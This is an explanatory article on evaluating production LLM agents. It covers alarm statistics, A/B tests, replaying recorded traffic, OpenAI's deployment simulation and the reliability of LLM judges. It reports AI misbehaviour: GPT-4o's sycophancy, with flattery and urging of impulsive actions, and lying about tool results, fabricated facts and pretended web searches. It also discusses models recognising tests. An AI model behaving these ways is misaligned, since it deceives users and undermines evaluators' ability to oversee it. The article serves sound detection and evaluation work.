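To compare the versions fairly, the shop can calculate each version's failure rate for each type of request, then weight those rates by the same mix of requests. The judge may also make more mistakes on some types than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the judge's errors separately for each group before combining the results.

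### Alarms that the team checks continuously

Suppose the shop compares each day's failure rate with the usual rate and investigates whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Repeating the same test as new data is added also raises the risk. With five evenly spaced checks, an ordinary 5% test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

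One such test keeps a running score like the one in Wald's method, but it starts at 1 and multiplies instead of adding. Suppose the normal failure rate is 3% and the shop wants to know if it rises to 6%:

```
after a failure: multiply the score by 0.06 / 0.03 = 2
after a success: multiply the score by 0.94 / 0.97 = 0.969
alarm:           when the score reaches 20
```

While the true rate is 3%, these factors average exactly 1, so the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the shop checks it. If the rate is 6% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 250 to 300 scored runs on average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule applied within a single run, where a model scores each step and the alarm warns that the run is likely to fail. The paper also explains that the guarantee weakens when the team has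 to estimate normal behaviour from limited data, as the shop would.

This score is slow to detect a fault that appears after a long good period. After 1,000 runs at the normal rate, it is typically below 0.0001, and it would then need more than 1,000 runs at the higher rate to reach 20. CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to data from agents' runs.

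CUSUM keeps restarting, so it will eventually give a false alarm, and the team has to choose how often it can accept one. With the alarm threshold at 10,000 instead of 20, the shop could expect at least 10,000 scored runs between false alarms and would detect a rise to 6% after about 750 runs. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but give more false alarms. This calculation assumes that the shop samples runs uniformly. If it samples flagged runs more heavily, it should keep a separate score for each group.

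An alarm means that the failure rate has probably changed, but it does not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes, including users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules for refusing requests. The team can use the versions and other fields in the traces to narrow these down.

### Assigning users to versions at random

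Even within one type of request, passive scoring may compare different kinds of customers. An A/B test avoids this by assigning customers to versions at random during the same period, so the groups differ only by chance. The shop should keep each customer on one version, since someone who received a wrong refund from version A may complain to version B.

According to Anthropic, A/B tests can take days or weeks, cover only changes the team deploys, and give little indication of why a result changed unless someone reads the conversations. They also expose some customers to a version that may be worse. Even so, monitoring companies are adding A/B testing for agents. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) covers a feature that lets teams compare agent versions on production traffic.

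Stopping an experiment as soon as the result looks good raises the false positive rate, just as checking an alarm repeatedly does. *Let Them Peek* (2026), a paper from Meta, explains that the standard procedure fixes the end date in advance, but experimenters frequently watch the results and stop early. A team can instead use a group sequential design, which limits the number of checks in advance and sets a stricter threshold for each than a single check would need. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

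Always-valid methods allow any number of checks, but usually need more data than a design with a few planned checks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed p-values that users can monitor continuously. Adobe released a testing service that uses intervals with the same property. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested these intervals on thousands of real experiments in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

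These methods help a team decide whether a version really does better on the chosen measure, but they can't correct a badly chosen one. If the shop judged its refund agent by customers' ratings, an A/B test would probably favour a version that also approved refunds on day 45, because customers like getting their money back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

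OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

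OpenAI then evaluated the update offline on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI created many candidate versions and gave a handful of them to users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

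Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its internal hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its deployment evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users.

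OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential." By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

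The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly, but people can prefer flattery in the moment and still be worse off for it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing. A model trained to win approval should do well when tested for it, so the result was not independent evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

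An A/B test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. OpenAI reverted to a March version called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. It kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, it could have shown at most that HH was the more sycophantic of the two.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That seems right in this case, because the testers had noticed something that no other check measured. It is less clear that such impressions should always block a release, since OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI would have done better to delay the release until it had written a test for the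 behaviour that bothered the testers.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment checks, planned an optional early testing phase for some releases, and said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

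By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy offline and online. On a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of replies and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users. The system card doesn't give the online rates themselves. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model might have learned to satisfy the grader. But this time the A/B test measured the behaviour OpenAI was worried about instead of whether users liked it.

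OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes evaluations for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which OpenAI added in October 2025. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

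## Testing a new version on recorded production traffic

A team can also use recorded production traffic to test its next version before release. It can turn a single failure into a permanent test task, or have the new version answer thousands of messages that customers sent to the old one.

### Turning a refund failure into a test

Suppose a customer of the online shop receives two $64 refunds for one pair of headphones. The trace shows that the first call to `issue_refund` timed out, so the agent called it again. But the payment system completed the first refund a few seconds after the timeout, so the refunds table now has two rows.

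The team first labels the failure, ideally in words that suggest a check. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a practitioner's guide, recommends labels like `missing_identity_verification` over vague ones like `tool_problem`. Here the label could be `repeated_refund_after_timeout`. The guide suggests finding related failures by reading 30 to 50 traces, taking notes, and sorting the notes into five or six categories.

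The shop might find 12 double refunds, nine after a timeout and three after the customer asked "Did that go through?" The two kinds look the same in the refunds table but have different causes, so they need two tasks. The guide recommends keeping one representative of each group and storing the IDs of the other traces with it. Nine copies of the timeout failure would cost more to run and give that fault nine times the weight in the average.

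The team also has to remove personal data. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank masks direct identifiers and redacts sensitive financial fields before it uses support conversations for evaluation. The design company Canva redacts its traces with fixed rules and a language model, according to Conffab's *How Canva built an Agentic Support Experience using Langfuse Observability*. For the refund task, the replacement email address must be the same in the customer's messages and the order record, or the redaction will make the identity check fail. Redaction can also distort grading. OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal data caused false reports that the model had fabricated facts (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

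Next, the team rebuilds the environment. The test database contains the order and no refunds, and the test payment system reports a timeout on the first call but completes the refund ten seconds later. If the payment system worked normally, the agent would never face this situation. For coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) starts a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) from the original version of the code and reruns the recorded commands. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte before it changes a step.

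The grader waits for the delayed refund to appear and then requires exactly one row. To confirm that the task reproduces the fault, the team runs the old version several times. If the old version never fails, the rebuilt environment is probably missing something. If it fails six times out of ten, a single pass by the new version is weak evidence of a fix, because the old version passes 40% of the time. A version that was no better would pass five times in a row only about 1% of the time.

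The fix could be to instruct the agent to look for an existing refund before retrying, or to change the refund tool so that it rejects duplicates. Gupta and colleagues recommend tools that are safe to call twice, because models may retry after a timeout.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to test a fix to an agent's tool without calling the model again. The software plays back the model's recorded request and runs the tool's new code on it. In one of the paper's six examples, the model had taken the refund amount from the order number, and the test checks that the tool's new limit stops the refund. All six tests failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. The tests would have been useless if the software had also played back the tool's result, because the recorded refund would have come back whatever the new code did.

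Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. Their tests caught every change that let the recorded action through, but 110 of the changes didn't alter the outcome for the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. The shop therefore needs variations on its task, including one where the first payment really failed and a retry is correct, because otherwise an agent that never retries would pass. If the fix is in the instructions, the model has to run live, because a recorded request can't show how the model responds to new wording.

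### What a set of past failures measures

The pass rate on these tasks doesn't estimate the pass rate for customers. OpenAI's similar set, Challenging Prompts, consists of production prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of its harassment prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, graders found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, a rate more than 300 times lower. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026).

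The team should rerun both versions on this set of failures, because some of the original failures were partly bad luck. Tasks that a regression gate flags for going from pass to fail should be rerun for the same reason. The set also doesn't test for faults that only the new version has.

Repeated tuning makes the score even less trustworthy. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions on 50 of these tasks, and each version has a true pass rate of 80%. The best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck. When Gupta and colleagues tuned the instructions for Nubank's LLM judges, they used 70% of the labeled examples for tuning and held out the other 30% to measure accuracy. Held-out tasks lose their value once developers start reacting to the results, so the shop must keep adding new ones.

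### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses a random sample of traffic instead of a collection of failures, so its results can serve as forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after release. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. Delete the current model's reply and everything after it.
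3. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
4. Scan the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and write graders for any that matter.
5. Measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

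Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information before the analysis. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover these.

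The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, assistance with violence, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A GPT-5 model graded the replies, so the forecasts also depend on its accuracy as a grader.

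### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was high partly because some behaviours are always far more common than others.

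The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it predicted that fabricated facts would halve when they increased, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Using the GPT-5.2 rate as the prediction would have been closer for both fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

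Williams and colleagues tested that assumption as a baseline for all 20 behaviours. The simulation had the smaller error for 11 of them but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error for 8 of those 11. However, a team deciding on a release doesn't yet know which behaviours will change that much.

The other baseline was Challenging Prompts, which covered nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the test couldn't show any change. With small changes included, the simulation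 was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation predicted exact rates for GPT-5.4 more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the researchers corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on April 20. The final forecasts were finished after the release, but they were blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

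The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour must have come mostly from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the simulation errors was running the model through different software from the live service, which they have since corrected.

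The scan for new misbehaviour has had one success, a retrospective test on GPT-5.1 which showed that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in this traffic. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

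OpenAI has since changed its method. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the results, which removes errors that affect both models equally. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health. The median simulation error, measured on GPT-5.5, had fallen to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old setup working until the results are in.

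### Why agents are harder to replay

A chat model's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which the team has on record, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", which gives a new model the recorded tool results. This works as long as the new model makes the same calls. For example, if a refund agent's old version looked up order A-1042 and the new version searches by email address instead, the recording contains no result for that search. Calling the real tools isn't safe, because an untested agent could issue real refunds.

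OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 runs of its coding agent by its employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The simulator could see the original run, so it could return the same result for an identical call and repeat failures such as a lost connection. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time of the original run, consult a database of past tool calls and results, and use read-only access to network services.

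To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another GPT-5.4 model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would give. This doesn't prove that the simulation is accurate, since GPT-5.4 both simulated and judged the endings and may miss mistakes in its own simulations. The test also used only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and the simulator's access to the original run helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the original one.

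A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, the simulated rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be slightly worse in several categories, for example by treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was low severity. The paper doesn't compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the evidence that forecasts come true is much stronger for chat than for agents.

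A simulated tool also can't reveal faults in the real one. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) warn in *Screen Before You Serve* that Nubank's tests of its support agents, which use simulated customers and tools, leave delays, stored data and side effects untested. If the simulated payment tool always succeeded immediately, the shop would never reproduce its double refund. The shop has an easier option than OpenAI did, because it can restore a test copy of its own database to its state at the time of each conversation and run the actual refund code on it.

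### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer before release than after. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they used monitors to search the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any thoughts about oversight.

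| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included coding problems, maths competition questions, and scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive or cheat. The copy of GPT-5.2 recognized them as tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

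This is good evidence that replayed traffic contains fewer clues that it is a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The simulated conversations also came from GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice the difference in style, and an agent might notice an odd tool result.

Test tasks for the refund agent should be harder to recognize as tests if they borrow the wording of real complaints than if they feature a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345.

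### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has access to its private traffic. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and graded the results for 19 behaviours.

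Estimates from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in real traffic, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Tests with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but means an auditor would often pick the wrong model.

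Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty. Results were worst for six behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, where errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat is a poor source of examples of these six behaviours because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled work with tools.

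Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the two rankings closely matched. But only OpenAI's models have been checked against private traffic, so the estimated rates may not hold for other companies' models. It seems reasonable to use WildChat for rough comparisons of chat behaviour, and to ask developers for evidence about agents.

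### When offline gains carry over to customers

Nubank has published some of the most detailed comparisons of offline and live results for agents. Gupta and colleagues tested successive versions of an agent that answers the question "Where is my card?" with live customers. The best versions had offline failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original's. Their live satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 37 points higher. Satisfaction hardly rose with a version that had made almost no improvement offline.

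However, the original version could only search documents or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could also track and replace cards. The comparison therefore shows that offline tests can detect large improvements, which are easier to detect than the effect of a small edit. Nubank also dropped versions that scored poorly offline, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of them.

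The size of the live gain was less predictable. Nubank's debt management agent reduced failures by only 3.5 points offline, but its satisfaction score rose by 40 points. The credit limit agent reduced two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, but its satisfaction score rose by only 4.5 points. A third agent, which explains products, failed less often offline but handled slightly fewer cases without human help in production, because some requests to its language model failed.

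The evidence from simulated customers is more limited. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and live failure rates for four versions of the card agent and found a correlation of 0.74. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance 26% of the time. The simulated customers also wrote too much. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers.

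Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent for managing cards. In offline tests, the chosen version made fewer unnecessary transfers to staff than an early version of the same agent (16.0% instead of 22.4%). In a live A/B test, it resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human help than the old card delivery agent. Because the baselines differ, the two gains don't measure the same change. Nubank later used simulations to help choose an open model for the agent that was cheaper to experiment with. The new model was better than the existing one at some things but much worse at reporting card status, which Nubank worked on before a live test. In that test, the new model resolved 8.8 percentage points more cases without human help, with no significant change in satisfaction.

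Offline gains don't carry over when the grader measures something other than the customer behavior the company wants. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) used an LLM judge to score how clearly news headlines described their articles, then compared the scores with clicks in 183 past A/B tests. Differences in the judge's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after a correction for noise. This weak relationship is unsurprising because a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. By contrast, *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's scores for product strategies and their results in A/B tests.

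Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that an LLM judge's agreement with people on individual replies doesn't show whether a team can skip an A/B test. For that, the team needs a record of the offline and live effects of similar past changes. In his worked example of a support agent, offline scores explain 60% of the variation in live effects over 200 past changes. The team would release a change without an A/B test only if the offline score rose by at least 2.94 points, which keeps the risk that the change has no benefit or does harm below 10%. It would reject a change without one if the score fell by at least 3.02 points. Even with such a strong relationship, 80% of changes would still need an A/B test.

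Once the team releases changes based on offline scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect customers, and the relationship between the scores and those effects could weaken without anyone noticing. To prevent this, Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of those changes.

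## How an LLM judge scores, and how to correct its score

The same LLM judge can score stored tasks, live traffic and replayed conversations. Its verdicts depend on the contents and wording of its prompt. A team that has measured the judge's errors can correct the pass rate for them.

### What the judge reads and returns

*AJ-Bench* (2026) provides a typical prompt for grading a whole run. The prompt includes the user's instruction and the full trace, then instructions to write an analysis and a verdict of true or false, in that order, with the verdict in an exact format that software can read. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that call tools, the judge also gets the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database. A judge that grades refunds also needs a list of database changes.

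The refund task above had three questions for the judge. A full prompt for the one about policy could look like this:

```
You are grading one refund conversation. You have:
  - the refund policy
  - all messages, tool calls and tool results
  - the database rows that changed during the run

Question: Does everything the agent told the customer about
refunds match the policy?

yes:      every statement agrees with the policy, in any wording
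no:       a statement contradicts the policy or adds a rule or
          promise that the policy does not contain
unknown:  the policy text is missing or cut off where you need it

Ignore tone, length and spelling.
Quote each statement you checked and the matching policy line.
Then write the answer alone on the last line.
```

If the agent wrote "The money will arrive within two days" and the policy gives no time limit, the judge should return that quote and the answer "no". The quotes let a person check the verdict in seconds. If the instructions left out the words "adds a rule or promise", one judge might pass this reply and another might fail it.

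The team also has to decide how to count "unknown" verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 70 of 100 runs, fails 15 and answers "unknown" for 15. Dropping the unknowns gives a pass rate of 82%, but even if the judge's other verdicts are all right, the rate could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, depending on how many of the unknown runs should pass. A person should grade those 15 runs if possible. Otherwise, a release gate can count them as failures.

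### Pass or fail, a scale, or a comparison

A judge can pass or fail each run, rate it on a scale, or compare two runs and choose the better one. A scale can record partial progress, but the team still needs a cutoff to decide what to release, and a score of 3 may mean different things on different runs.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of verdict on agents that use websites. One judge rated runs from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, and 52.5% of the runs it passed had succeeded. For a pass-or-fail judge built on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 67.7%. The first judge read summaries of how each page changed, while the second read the list of actions and the final page, so the scale may not be the cause of the difference.

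Comparing two runs helps when quality is hard to define for a single run, as when judging which of two refusals is kinder. But the result is a win rate, and the better of two refund runs may still have paid the wrong customer, so a regression gate needs a separate verdict on each run.

Separate verdicts on each criterion also make a failure easier to diagnose. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge graded phone-operating agents criterion by criterion and agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 runs. This result supports using narrow criteria but doesn't show that they work better than a single overall verdict. Lù and colleagues had their judge answer three questions in one response, which costs less than sending a long trace to three judges.

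### Order, length and wording

Zheng and colleagues made LLM judges popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and documented the judges' main biases. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But judges also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge model had written them.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Asking a judge the same question again doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated tests, yet both had a strong position bias.

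*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) likewise finds that position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 judges. Slightly older models can still be badly affected. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges had to choose between two summaries, and swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. A team that compares runs should therefore judge each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the two verdicts agree. Grading one run at a time avoids position bias.

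Studies disagree about whether an answer's length affects an LLM judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of its 2026 judges. The second study counted how often rewriting an answer changed the verdict. This tests cause more directly than a correlation across thousands of different answers, which can hide an effect. It seems safer to assume that padding can still help an answer.

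The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and evidence blocks. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with sources 85.8% of the time, and extra length didn't explain the effect. A refund agent that writes "according to section 4.2 of our policy" might gain the same advantage.

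Telling the judges to ignore citations removed this preference, but it also made them worse at noticing real differences. Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the answer with sources left out a step in the argument. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under stricter instructions, the judges called many of these pairs ties, though they still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong. Splitting the work into two calls, one to strip the citation formatting and one to compare the answers, recovered nearly all the lost distinctions. A team that adds a warning to its judge's prompt should therefore recheck cases where the judge used to be right.

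### How well judges grade whole runs

Grading an agent's run is harder than grading an answer because the decisive evidence may be one step among hundreds. Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs on websites and tested 12 LLM judges against the experts' labels. A judge's precision is the share of the runs it passed that had succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it passed.

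| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules in code | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, pass or fail | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scale of 1 to 5 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge exceeded 70% precision overall, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed had failed. The rules written in code, by contrast, rejected 44% of successful runs.

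Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 runs from the same benchmark, and its general-purpose judges had precision of 77–89% but recall of only 35–65%. They reliably detected when an agent repeated itself but often failed to detect unwanted side effects, where their F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 27–34%. For the refund agent, the task's database check catches side effects much better.

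*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the model and on how the run was presented to it. Two human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges' accuracy is close to the rate at which people agree with each other.

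A simple judge that read the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots performed as well as far more elaborate systems. Showing it only the last screenshot lowered its performance by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Some judges built on GPT-5-mini rejected successful runs because they relied on the final screen and missed a success earlier in the run. Judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B more often accepted partial work or overlooked a condition, such as a request for the *nearest* parking lot.

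Sending more of the run to the judge has practical limits. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has the judge assess every step of a computer-use run, so one request could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 MB. The paper got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

If 95 of 100 refund runs succeed, a judge that passes everything agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time. It also misses every failure. Two separate rates reveal this:

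```
sensitivity  q1 = share of truly successful runs that the judge passes
specificity  q0 = share of truly failed runs that the judge fails
Youden's J      = q1 + q0 − 1
```

The judge that passes everything has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so its J is 0. A judge that tosses a coin also has a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa is better than raw agreement, but it changes with the agent's success rate even when the judge stays the same. This is how a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% would look on two sets of runs:

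| | 80% of runs succeed | 95% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.34 |
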